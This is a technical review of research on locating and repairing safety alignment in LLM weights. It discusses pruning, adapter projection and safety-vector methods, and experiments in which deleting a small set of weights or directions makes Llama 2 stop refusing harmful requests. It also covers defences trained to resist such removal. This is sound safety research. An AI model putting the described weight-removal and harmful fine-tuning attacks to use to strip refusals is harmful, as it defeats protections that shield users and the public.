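An adapter with eight equal singular values scores 0.125. If one value is four times as large as each of the other seven, the score is 4/11, or about 0.36. S³LoRA deletes the ten adapters with the highest scores, on the theory that a change concentrated in one direction is more likely to be unstable and unsafe. This is almost the reverse of low-singular-value selection because it targets adapters with one dominant component, though it also deletes their smaller components.

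Before computing the score, S³LoRA scales the rows and columns of the update to equal length, which reduces the influence of outliers. It later multiplies all the singular values by the average row and column lengths to restore information about size. This barely affects the ranking, because the same factor appears in the score's numerator and denominator. The score therefore measures an update's shape rather than its size, so if S³LoRA works, it is less likely than SPLoRA to work by picking the largest updates.

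The main experiment is a poor test of whether S³LoRA restores safety, because fine-tuning did no measurable damage to undo. Ao and Rumchurn fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat to plan tasks for an AI agent, and fine-tuning alone lowered ASR from 3.7% to 2.4%. S³LoRA lowered it further to 1.2%. On a second set of agent tasks, ASR was 22.1% before fine-tuning, 21.2% after it and 16.3% after pruning with S³LoRA. SPLoRA reached a slightly lower 15.7% on those tasks.

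ASR was higher after fine-tuning on two ordinary language tasks. S³LoRA lowered it from 25.3% to 4.8% for Llama2-7B-chat trained on general instructions, and from 20.2% to 5.9% for Gemma 7B trained on dialogue summaries. SPLoRA lowered it to 5.6% and 6.1%, respectively.

The utility figures for the Gemma test are doubtful. All five word-overlap scores match, to two decimal places, scores that Ao and colleagues reported for a different model, Llama 3 8B. The score for S³LoRA matches the earlier paper's score for SPLoRA. At least one of the two tables probably contains an error.

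Ao and Rumchurn compare their way of computing singular values with plain SVD. On one task, plain SVD gave an ASR of 6.0%, compared with 4.8% for their method. They do not test deleting ten random adapters or the ten with the lowest scores. Deleting the lowest-scoring ten would be a particularly good control, because it would remove the same number of adapters and, according to the theory, should help little.

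### Adding back part of a safety vector

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repair a model by adding to its weights. They first deliberately damage an aligned model by training it on 500 harmful answers, then subtract the damaged weights from the aligned ones to get a safety vector, which points from unsafe to safe behaviour. RESTA, an earlier method by Bhardwaj and colleagues, adds a whole safety vector to the fine-tuned model, which can hurt ordinary performance.

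LSSF adds only part of the safety vector. Zhou and colleagues collect the aligned model's refusals of 128 harmful requests, standardise each layer's outputs and decompose them, much as ActSVD does. They project the safety vector onto the top output directions and add the result to the model, discarding the part that lies along the weakest directions. The number of directions kept in each layer depends on how evenly the squared singular values are spread.

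This kept much more utility than adding the whole vector. After Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify news, the model refused only 4% of AdvBench prompts.

| Llama 3.1 8B | News accuracy | AdvBench refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 0.86 | 4% |
| RESTA (whole safety vector) | 0.69 | 51% |
| LSSF (projected safety vector) | 0.85 | 100% |

On a harder classification task, accuracy was 0.64 with LSSF and 0.25 with RESTA. LSSF's advantage was much smaller in Qwen2.5 7B. The refusal rate on AdvBench was 100% with LSSF and 99% with RESTA, and accuracy on the news task was 0.92 with both.

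Zhou and colleagues take the results as evidence that safety has a low-rank subspace separate from general ability, while Ponkshe and colleagues conclude the opposite. Both sets of results could be right, because LSSF chooses directions from activity during refusals instead of from the largest changes in alignment. But LSSF does not protect the directions used for ordinary text. Projection also makes the added vector smaller, so RESTA's accuracy may be poor only because it added too large a vector.

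Other results show that the amount added matters. A small set of directions gave incomplete safety, but Zhou and colleagues brought it close to the aligned model's level by giving the strongest directions more than 2.5 times their normal weight. Keeping more directions at normal weight also worked. A researcher could separate the effect of direction from that of size by adding the whole safety vector at several strengths and comparing the best result with LSSF.

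The closest comparison to a random control is with DARE, a model-merging method that drops random entries of an update and scales up the rest to compensate. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks, which raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98% but lowered its score on a test of following precise instructions from 81.7 to 35.0.

Adding only the projected part of this training to the original model kept refusals at 98% and the instruction score at 81.9. With DARE, refusals were also 98%, but the instruction score was only 45.9. DARE enlarges the surviving entries to preserve the update's average effect, so it should behave much like the full update. The result therefore shows that projection does better than random dropping with compensation, but not that it would do better than shrinking the update or projecting it onto a random subspace of the same rank.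 The main experiments include neither control.

### Shrinking an update by direction

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, shrink parts of an adapter without deleting any of them outright. They decompose the alignment update and take enough top input and output directions to hold 95% of its squared norm. They then split the adapter's update into four parts, according to whether its inputs and its outputs lie inside or outside these alignment directions. The part inside both stays unchanged. Each of the other parts, *b*, is multiplied by

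$$\gamma_b=\frac{1}{1+E_b/E_{\text{ref}}},\qquad E_{\text{ref}}=E_{\text{inside}}+0.05\,E_{\text{total}}$$

where *E* is squared norm. The larger a part is compared with the one inside both sets of directions, the more it shrinks.

Suppose the part inside both holds 10% of the update's squared norm, the two mixed parts hold 20% each and the part outside both holds 50%. *E*ref is then 15%. The formula multiplies the mixed parts by 0.43 and the outside part by 0.23, which leaves about 20% of the original squared norm. Multiplying the whole update by 0.45 would leave the same amount. The formula would multiply an update entirely outside the alignment directions by about 0.05.

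The last step returns the update to its original rank of 16. Splitting the update and rescaling the parts can raise its rank to as much as 32, so this step may delete up to 16 of the smallest singular components. The method therefore includes low-singular-value removal, but Marchenko Breneur and colleagues do not test it separately.

They fine-tuned two models on 19,000 examples of following precise instructions and 1,000 unsafe answers. The table shows accuracy on an instruction-following test and attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, which they measured by searching the models' answers for refusal phrases.

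| Method | Llama 3.2 3B accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B ASR | Gemma 3 4B accuracy | Gemma 3 4B ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| SPLoRA | 81.2% | 52.3% | 86.8% | 50.2% |
| RESTA | 66.5% | 5.2% | 63.6% | 6.5% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

CSULoRA removed all of the rise in ASR in both models. It kept 60% of the accuracy gain in Llama, and in Gemma its accuracy was slightly higher than the unrepaired adapter's. SPLoRA hardly helped in either model, although it had removed most of the damage in its own study. The training here used ten times as many unsafe answers as that study. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also ran the other methods mostly with default settings, so SPLoRA might do better with tuning. SafeLoRA nearly restored Gemma's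 safety but did nothing for Llama, so success on one model does not reliably predict success on another.

In Llama, nearly all the harm disappeared and a little over half of the utility gain remained, which is the pattern plain shrinking would produce. Gemma kept its full accuracy gain. Shrinking could also explain that if the original adapter had overshot, but the published results are not enough to tell this apart from a real benefit of the alignment directions. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that these directions may be noisy or mixed with learning unrelated to safety, and cite an earlier version of Ponkshe and colleagues' paper.

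Two controls would show, without new training, whether the directions matter. The first multiplies the whole adapter by a single number, chosen so that accuracy matches CSULoRA's, and compares ASR. The second builds the four parts from the same number of directions as CSULoRA, but chooses them at random, and applies the same formula.

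## What removal shows about location

Removal experiments usually support an argument about where safety lies in a network. If S is the set of weights or directions that a researcher removes, the argument has four steps:

1. Removing S ends refusals.
2. Removing random sets matched to S does not.
3. The model's ordinary abilities survive the removal of S.
4. Therefore the model's safety lies in S.

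In Llama2-7B-chat, the evidence for step 1 is strong for bare requests. The evidence for step 2 comes mostly from controls on other models. Step 3 holds for the six-rank deletion, as far as six multiple-choice benchmarks can measure, and less well for the deletion of 2.41% of the weights. Even perfect evidence for these three steps would not establish step 4, because random removal can't show whether other sets matter as much as S.

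Suppose a model refuses only if ten separate sets of weights all work, and each set contains 2% of the model's weights and has no effect on ordinary text. Removing any one set would end refusals. Removing a random 2% of all weights would remove only about 2% of each set, so refusals would probably survive. A researcher who had found one of the ten sets would therefore observe steps 1 to 3 and wrongly conclude that safety lies in that set alone.

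A better test is to exclude S, rescore the remaining weights and remove the best set among them. Orgad and colleagues did something similar by deleting the next-highest-scoring group of weights behind harmful answers. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less than deleting the top group did.

### Four claims about the removed set

"Safety lies in S" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

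| Claim | Test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| S is needed for refusals | Remove S from the original model | Strong for bare requests in Llama 2 |
| S is enough for refusals | Add S to a model that does not refuse | Untested for the Llama 2 weights; positive for neuron activity in three models |
| S is specific to safety | Compare removals at equal loss of utility | Good for six ranks in one model, weaker for weights |
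| S is the only such set | Exclude or protect S and look for another | Mostly negative |

A set can be needed for a refusal without being enough to produce one. Wei and colleagues describe refusing a request for help with fraud as a sequence of tasks in which the model has to understand the request, recognise that it is harmful and then write a suitable refusal. If any of these tasks fails, so does the refusal, but no single task can produce it. Conversely, if either of two sets can produce a refusal, each is enough and neither is needed, so removing only one doesn't stop the refusal.

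Chen and colleagues came closest to testing whether a set of neurons or weights is enough to make a model safe. They copied the activity of selected neurons into less safe versions of three models and restored most of the safety gain. A similar test for Llama 2 would copy the 2.41% of weights from the chat model into the base model, which Meta also released. Success would be strong evidence that those weights are enough, but failure would be hard to interpret because they developed alongside the rest of the chat model and may not work without it.

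### How much safety and utility overlap

To see whether safety has weights of its own, Wei and colleagues compared the weights that scored in the top 5% for refusals with those in the top 5% for ordinary instructions. For each matrix they computed the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The index is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. Across all of Llama2-7B-chat, just over half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights, an index of about 0.35. Two unrelated rankings would give about 0.03.

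They also compared the top 100 output directions for refusals with the top 100 for ordinary instructions, using the overlap formula that Ponkshe and colleagues applied to fine-tuning updates. Two random sets of 100 directions out of 4,096 would overlap by about 0.02.

Both measures were lower in MLP matrices than in attention matrices. Wei and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers "appear to encode more differentiated behaviors". This agrees with the experiment in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, where copying MLP weights restored much more refusal than copying attention weights.

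Something other than safety could cause the low overlap, however. The refusals are short, repetitive and full of apologies, while the ordinary instructions cover many subjects. Any narrow kind of text, such as recipes, might use different MLP weights from general text. Harmless apologies, such as a model explaining that it can't check today's weather, would be a useful comparison. If the top weights for these apologies overlapped with the utility weights as little as the top weights for refusals do, apologising would explain the low overlap in the MLP weights.

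The index also compares how weights rank, not what they do. Two behaviours can depend on the same weight in opposite ways, and the weight would still count as shared because the SNIP score ignores the sign.

### Freezing the top safety weights

Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing the weights with the highest safety scores would stop fine-tuning on harmless examples from weakening refusals. They froze these weights in Llama2-7B-chat and then fine-tuned it on 10, 50 or 100 such examples. The table gives the ASR on bare requests.

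| Training examples | Nothing frozen | 9.61% frozen | 28.83% frozen | 48.05% frozen | 67.27% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

With 67% of the weights frozen, training on 100 examples still gave an ASR of 0.89. The difference from 0.94 is five prompts out of 100, which could be chance.

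The smallest freeze, shown in the 9.61% column, matches the top 10% of weights in the linear layers, which hold about 96% of the model's parameters. The 2.41% deletion drew only on the top 5% by safety score. If both experiments used the same scores, the smallest freeze protected every weight in that deletion, but the freeze made no measurable difference.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create alternative pathways around the original safety mechanism. That would mean behaviour can change without any change to S, but S could still be needed in the original model. Suppose the model refuses whenever a total is above zero, and S contributes 3 while everything else contributes −1. The total is 2, so the model refuses. Removing S leaves −1, so the model complies. If S is instead frozen at 3 while training pushes everything else to −4, the total is again −1, and the model complies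 with S intact.

Freezing did help when there were only 10 examples, lowering the ASR from 0.53 to 0.23. But this is weak evidence for the safety scores, because freezing two thirds of a model limits how far it can change in a few steps, whichever weights stay fixed. Freezing a random 67% for comparison would show how much of the protection came from the choice of weights.

### Changing behaviour from elsewhere in the network

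Research on factual knowledge had already found that the place where a model stores something can differ from the places where a researcher can change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, such as the country a city is in. They located each fact with causal tracing, which works in three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its internal values.
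2. Run it again with noise added to the words that name the subject, so that the model loses the answer.
3. Copy the saved values back into a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

They then tried to replace the fact with a false one by making a rank-one change to an MLP matrix in a single layer. If facts have to be edited where the model stores them, edits should work best in layers with strong tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for this edit, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

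The average editing score was above 96% of the maximum in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer alone explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Locating facts by setting internal values to zero, which is closer to deletion, led to the same overall conclusion.

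Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in other layers. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In their view, researchers use tracing and editing to answer different questions, so a successful edit may add no evidence about location.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) showed how a random control can mislead. They tested Alpaca-7B, a model fine-tuned from the first Llama, on questions that people often answer wrongly. An earlier method used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads as the location of truthfulness, then shifted those heads' activity to make answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of shift to 16 random sets of heads. The chosen heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many random sets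 had no noticeable effect.

They then replaced this fixed recipe with the best edit they could find for each set of heads, training a small change that could write only through those heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but editing random sets often worked equally well. The first comparison had shown only that the fixed recipe suited the chosen heads, not that other heads couldn't control truthfulness. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 single heads picked at random. Five were as effective as the full fine-tuning, and none of those five had high probing accuracy.

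These edits are less local than they sound. The formula limits where an edit is applied, but the strength of even a "single-head" edit at each word depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The probed heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may influence what the model treats as true without controlling the text it generates.

Deletion is a more restrictive test than editing. A trained edit can add a new signal that overrides the rest of the network, whereas deletion can only remove signals, so the success of random edits does not imply that random deletions would end refusals. The failure of random deletions is also weak evidence that S is the only location, because zeroing weights is one crude change and a better change in the same place might work.

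*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues, against Hase and colleagues, that the method of localisation matters. It distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that turn it into an answer. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to find the answer components, and edits there were less robust because the knowledge remained available earlier in the model. Editing the lookup components kept the information from entering later layers in any form. Refusal might divide similarly, with some components recognising harm and others producing the apology. The scores computed on short refusals could easily favour the components that produce the apology.

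A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows the true location of refusal in a trained model. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing localisation methods with one another shows only whether they agree. It instead chooses which parameters will store a piece of knowledge before the model learns it, so researchers can check each method's answer against the known location. Researchers could test SNIP with set difference in the same way, by training a base model to refuse while changing only a chosen 2% of its weights, then checking whether the method finds those weights. Success on this test would not guarantee success on ordinary chat models, whose training puts no such limit on where refusal can develop.

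### Training refusal to survive removal

Defence studies from 2026 train models to keep refusing after the neurons most closely linked to refusal are removed. If this works, a network of the same size and design can support refusal more redundantly.

*Mask2Shield* switches off a selected set of feed-forward dimensions while the model trains on harmful requests, so the rest of the network has to produce the refusal. On harmless requests, the full model learns to match its original answers. The researchers then score the retrained model again and remove the dimensions that now rank highest. Across ten models, removing the highest-ranked dimensions led to between 80 and 279 harmful answers to 313 prompts before the extra training, and between 1 and 44 after it.

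For Llama 3.2 1B, the number fell from 265 to 4. In a separate test, the researchers removed increasing shares of the retrained model's dimensions in order of their safety scores.

| Share removed | Harmful successes, top-scored | Harmful successes, random | Valid outputs, top-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 313 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 | 313 |
| 2% | 11 | 2 | 313 |
| 5% | 18 | 2 | 213 |
| 10% | 16 | 2 | 0 |

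The 16 successes recorded at 10% cannot be real help with harmful requests, because no output was valid. In this model, removing more of the top-ranked dimensions destroyed coherent writing before it ended most refusals.

The retrained model still shows some sign of localisation. At 2% removal, every output was valid, and removing top-scored dimensions gave 11 successes, compared with 2 for random ones. If the two removals were equally harmful, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.02. The scores therefore probably still identify dimensions that matter for refusal, though these now account for very few of the model's refusals.

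In the most useful control, the researchers repeated the training with no dimensions switched off and with a random set of the same size switched off. They then removed the top-scored dimensions, and the table shows how many of the 313 prompts produced harmful answers.

| Model | Nothing switched off | Random set | Selected set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 220 | 209 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 120 | 103 | 7 |
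| Qwen2.5 3B | 225 | 217 | 4 |

Training without the selected set made a very large difference, while training without the random set made little, probably because the model could already refuse without those dimensions and had nothing to relearn. This supports the view that refusal in the original models depended on a small, identifiable part of the network. The random set had as many dimensions as the selected set but was not matched for activity, so a random set of equally active dimensions would be a stricter test.

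A model could also resist removal by refusing everything. When the researchers dropped the part of training that preserves harmless answers, attacks almost always failed, but refusal phrases appeared in 27 to 73 of 100 answers to maths problems. With the complete method, no answers contained refusal phrases. But maths problems are easy to tell from harmful requests, so this result does not rule out more refusals of harmless questions about medicine or chemistry.

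*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while a developer fine-tunes a model for another task. It identifies the neurons most associated with harmful requests, trains the model to refuse without them, and updates the selection as the model changes. When safety neurons were removed from models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the defence reduced the ASR from 0.89 to 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.83 to 0.02 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.81 to 0.02 in Falcon3 7B. It lowered accuracy on four ordinary tasks by 0.01 to 0.07.

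In the NeuronGuard study, Gao and colleagues describe this as spreading safety signals over more neurons. The ASR results fit that description but do not measure the spread. Refusal might instead have moved to another small set of neurons that the attack's selection rule misses. Researchers could test for spread more directly by counting how many neurons they have to remove, under several selection rules, before the model stops refusing.

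One comparison suggests that the set of important neurons changes during training. Gao and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.29 in Llama with a fixed selection of neurons and 0.04 when they updated the selection. But the fixed selection came from another defence, which chooses neurons by a different rule, so the gap reflects both the updating and the change of rule.

The study's mathematical guarantee doesn't establish redundancy either. It assumes that an attack can succeed by exploiting any one of *s* safety neurons, each with an independent probability α:

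$$P = 1-(1-\alpha)^s$$

When α is 0.1, the probability is 65% for 10 neurons and 88% for 20. Under this formula, spreading safety over more neurons makes an attack easier, but if the neurons were true backups for one another, an attacker would have to disable all of them. The guarantee improves because it is calculated as if an attacker could not reach the neurons switched off in training, although the finished model uses them normally.

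Both defences show that refusal in these networks does not have to be concentrated in a few neurons. A map of the safety neurons describes one set of trained weights. Further training can make the map obsolete, but that does not make it wrong for the original model.

### What deletion can miss

Even within a single unchanged model, deletion is a limited test, partly because it can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. For example, a neuron whose activity is close to 5 on every prompt doesn't help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But training has adjusted the next layer to an input near 5, so setting the neuron to zero may disrupt that layer and end refusals.

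Good performance on ordinary tasks does not fully rule out this explanation, because a set chosen for its activity during refusals may change the network's inputs most on the prompts the model refuses. A researcher could test this by replacing each deleted contribution with its average over harmful and harmless prompts instead of with zero. For deleted weights, this means adding a constant to the layer's output. If refusals returned, the model had failed because it lost a usual value, and if they did not, the deleted part probably carried information that varied between prompts.

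Later layers can also compensate for a deletion. Suppose an early layer normally adds 3 to a refusal total, and a later layer adds 3 only when the total is too low. In the intact model, only the early layer adds to the total. If it is deleted, the later layer adds 3 instead, so the model still refuses and the early layer looks irrelevant. The overriding effect that Hase and colleagues propose makes such compensation plausible, but they studied facts and did not measure it for refusals.

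Compensation mainly weakens negative results. Deleting 55% of Llama 2's weights, chosen for their low safety scores, left refusals of bare requests intact. The model can therefore refuse without those weights, but they may still contribute to refusals when present. A researcher could look for compensation by measuring how much each later layer contributes to a refusal before and after the deletion.

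A related problem is that SNIP scores weights one at a time, so it can overlook two weights that back each other up. The set it selects may also contain many weights that do nothing. Deletion tests the whole set at once, so if refusals end after 156 million weights are removed, that does not show that most of them mattered. Restoring a random half of the set would help narrow it down. If refusals stayed absent, removing the other half was enough to stop them, and the process could be repeated on that half. Different random halves might lead to different small sets, which would be evidence that no single set is the location of safety.

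### Refusal and the rest of safety

Almost all these experiments measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that standard benchmarks "may not cover all definitions of safety and harm". A model can also be unsafe by giving bad medical advice, revealing private information or encouraging someone in a crisis to do something harmful, even when the request sounds harmless. None of the Llama 2 deletion experiments tested for such behaviour.

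Refusal combines several abilities. A pruned model may fail to recognise that a request is harmful, recognise the harm but no longer treat it as a reason to decline, or just be less likely to begin with "I am sorry". ASR does not distinguish between these failures. Many of the weights that Wei and colleagues removed probably affect how a reply starts, since scoring weights on only the opening words of refusals worked about as well as scoring them on full refusals.

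A simple test would be to ask the pruned model whether each request is harmful, without asking it to comply. If it still answered correctly, pruning had spared its ability to recognize harm and damaged a later step in producing a refusal. If it answered incorrectly, the removed part might belong to the model's general understanding of harm, and the loss could affect much more than refusals.

Safety can also depend on what a model is able to write when it doesn't refuse. When Orgad and colleagues removed weights that support harmful text, harmful answers became less common even with refusal disabled. A map of only the weights behind refusal therefore misses other weights that affect safety.

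### Localised or entangled

The case for localisation is strongest when it combines methods with different weaknesses. In Llama2-7B-chat, removing six directions per matrix ended most refusals with no measured loss of accuracy. In eight newer models, removing selected neurons had a much larger effect than removing random ones. Copying the activity of a small share of neurons made three less safe models behave more safely, which damage to the network could not explain. The defence experiments worked only when training switched off the selected dimensions. If refusal were spread evenly through the network, each of these results would need a separate explanation.

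Supporters of entanglement can accept all of that and still deny that any part of the network serves safety alone. In Llama 2, the top safety and utility weights overlap heavily, and deleting the top safety weights outright reduced the model's accuracy to chance. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of alignment updates strengthened both useful and harmful training, compared with random directions. On this view, refusal relies on the same machinery as everything else for understanding requests and writing replies. Set difference and orthogonal projection would then find the small remainder that ordinary benchmarks don't test.

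The two positions differ most clearly on that remainder. If it is specific to safety, removing it should leave every other ability intact, including those that multiple-choice questions don't measure. If it is part of a more general mechanism, broader tests should show other losses, perhaps in following instructions, declining impossible requests or correcting a user's false assumptions. The last two are good to test because they resemble refusal but have little to do with harm.

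The six-rank deletion is the best candidate for such a test because it caused no measured loss of ability. But it is a single result from one model, and it did not replicate on the larger Llama 2 model. For now, the evidence suggests that ordinary safety training leaves refusal unusually dependent on a small part of the network, though nobody has shown that this part does nothing else. Repeating the six-rank deletion on several newer models would do more to settle the question than another search for smaller safety regions. These experiments would compare it with removing random directions that have a matching effect on ordinary text, and would test a much broader set of abilities.
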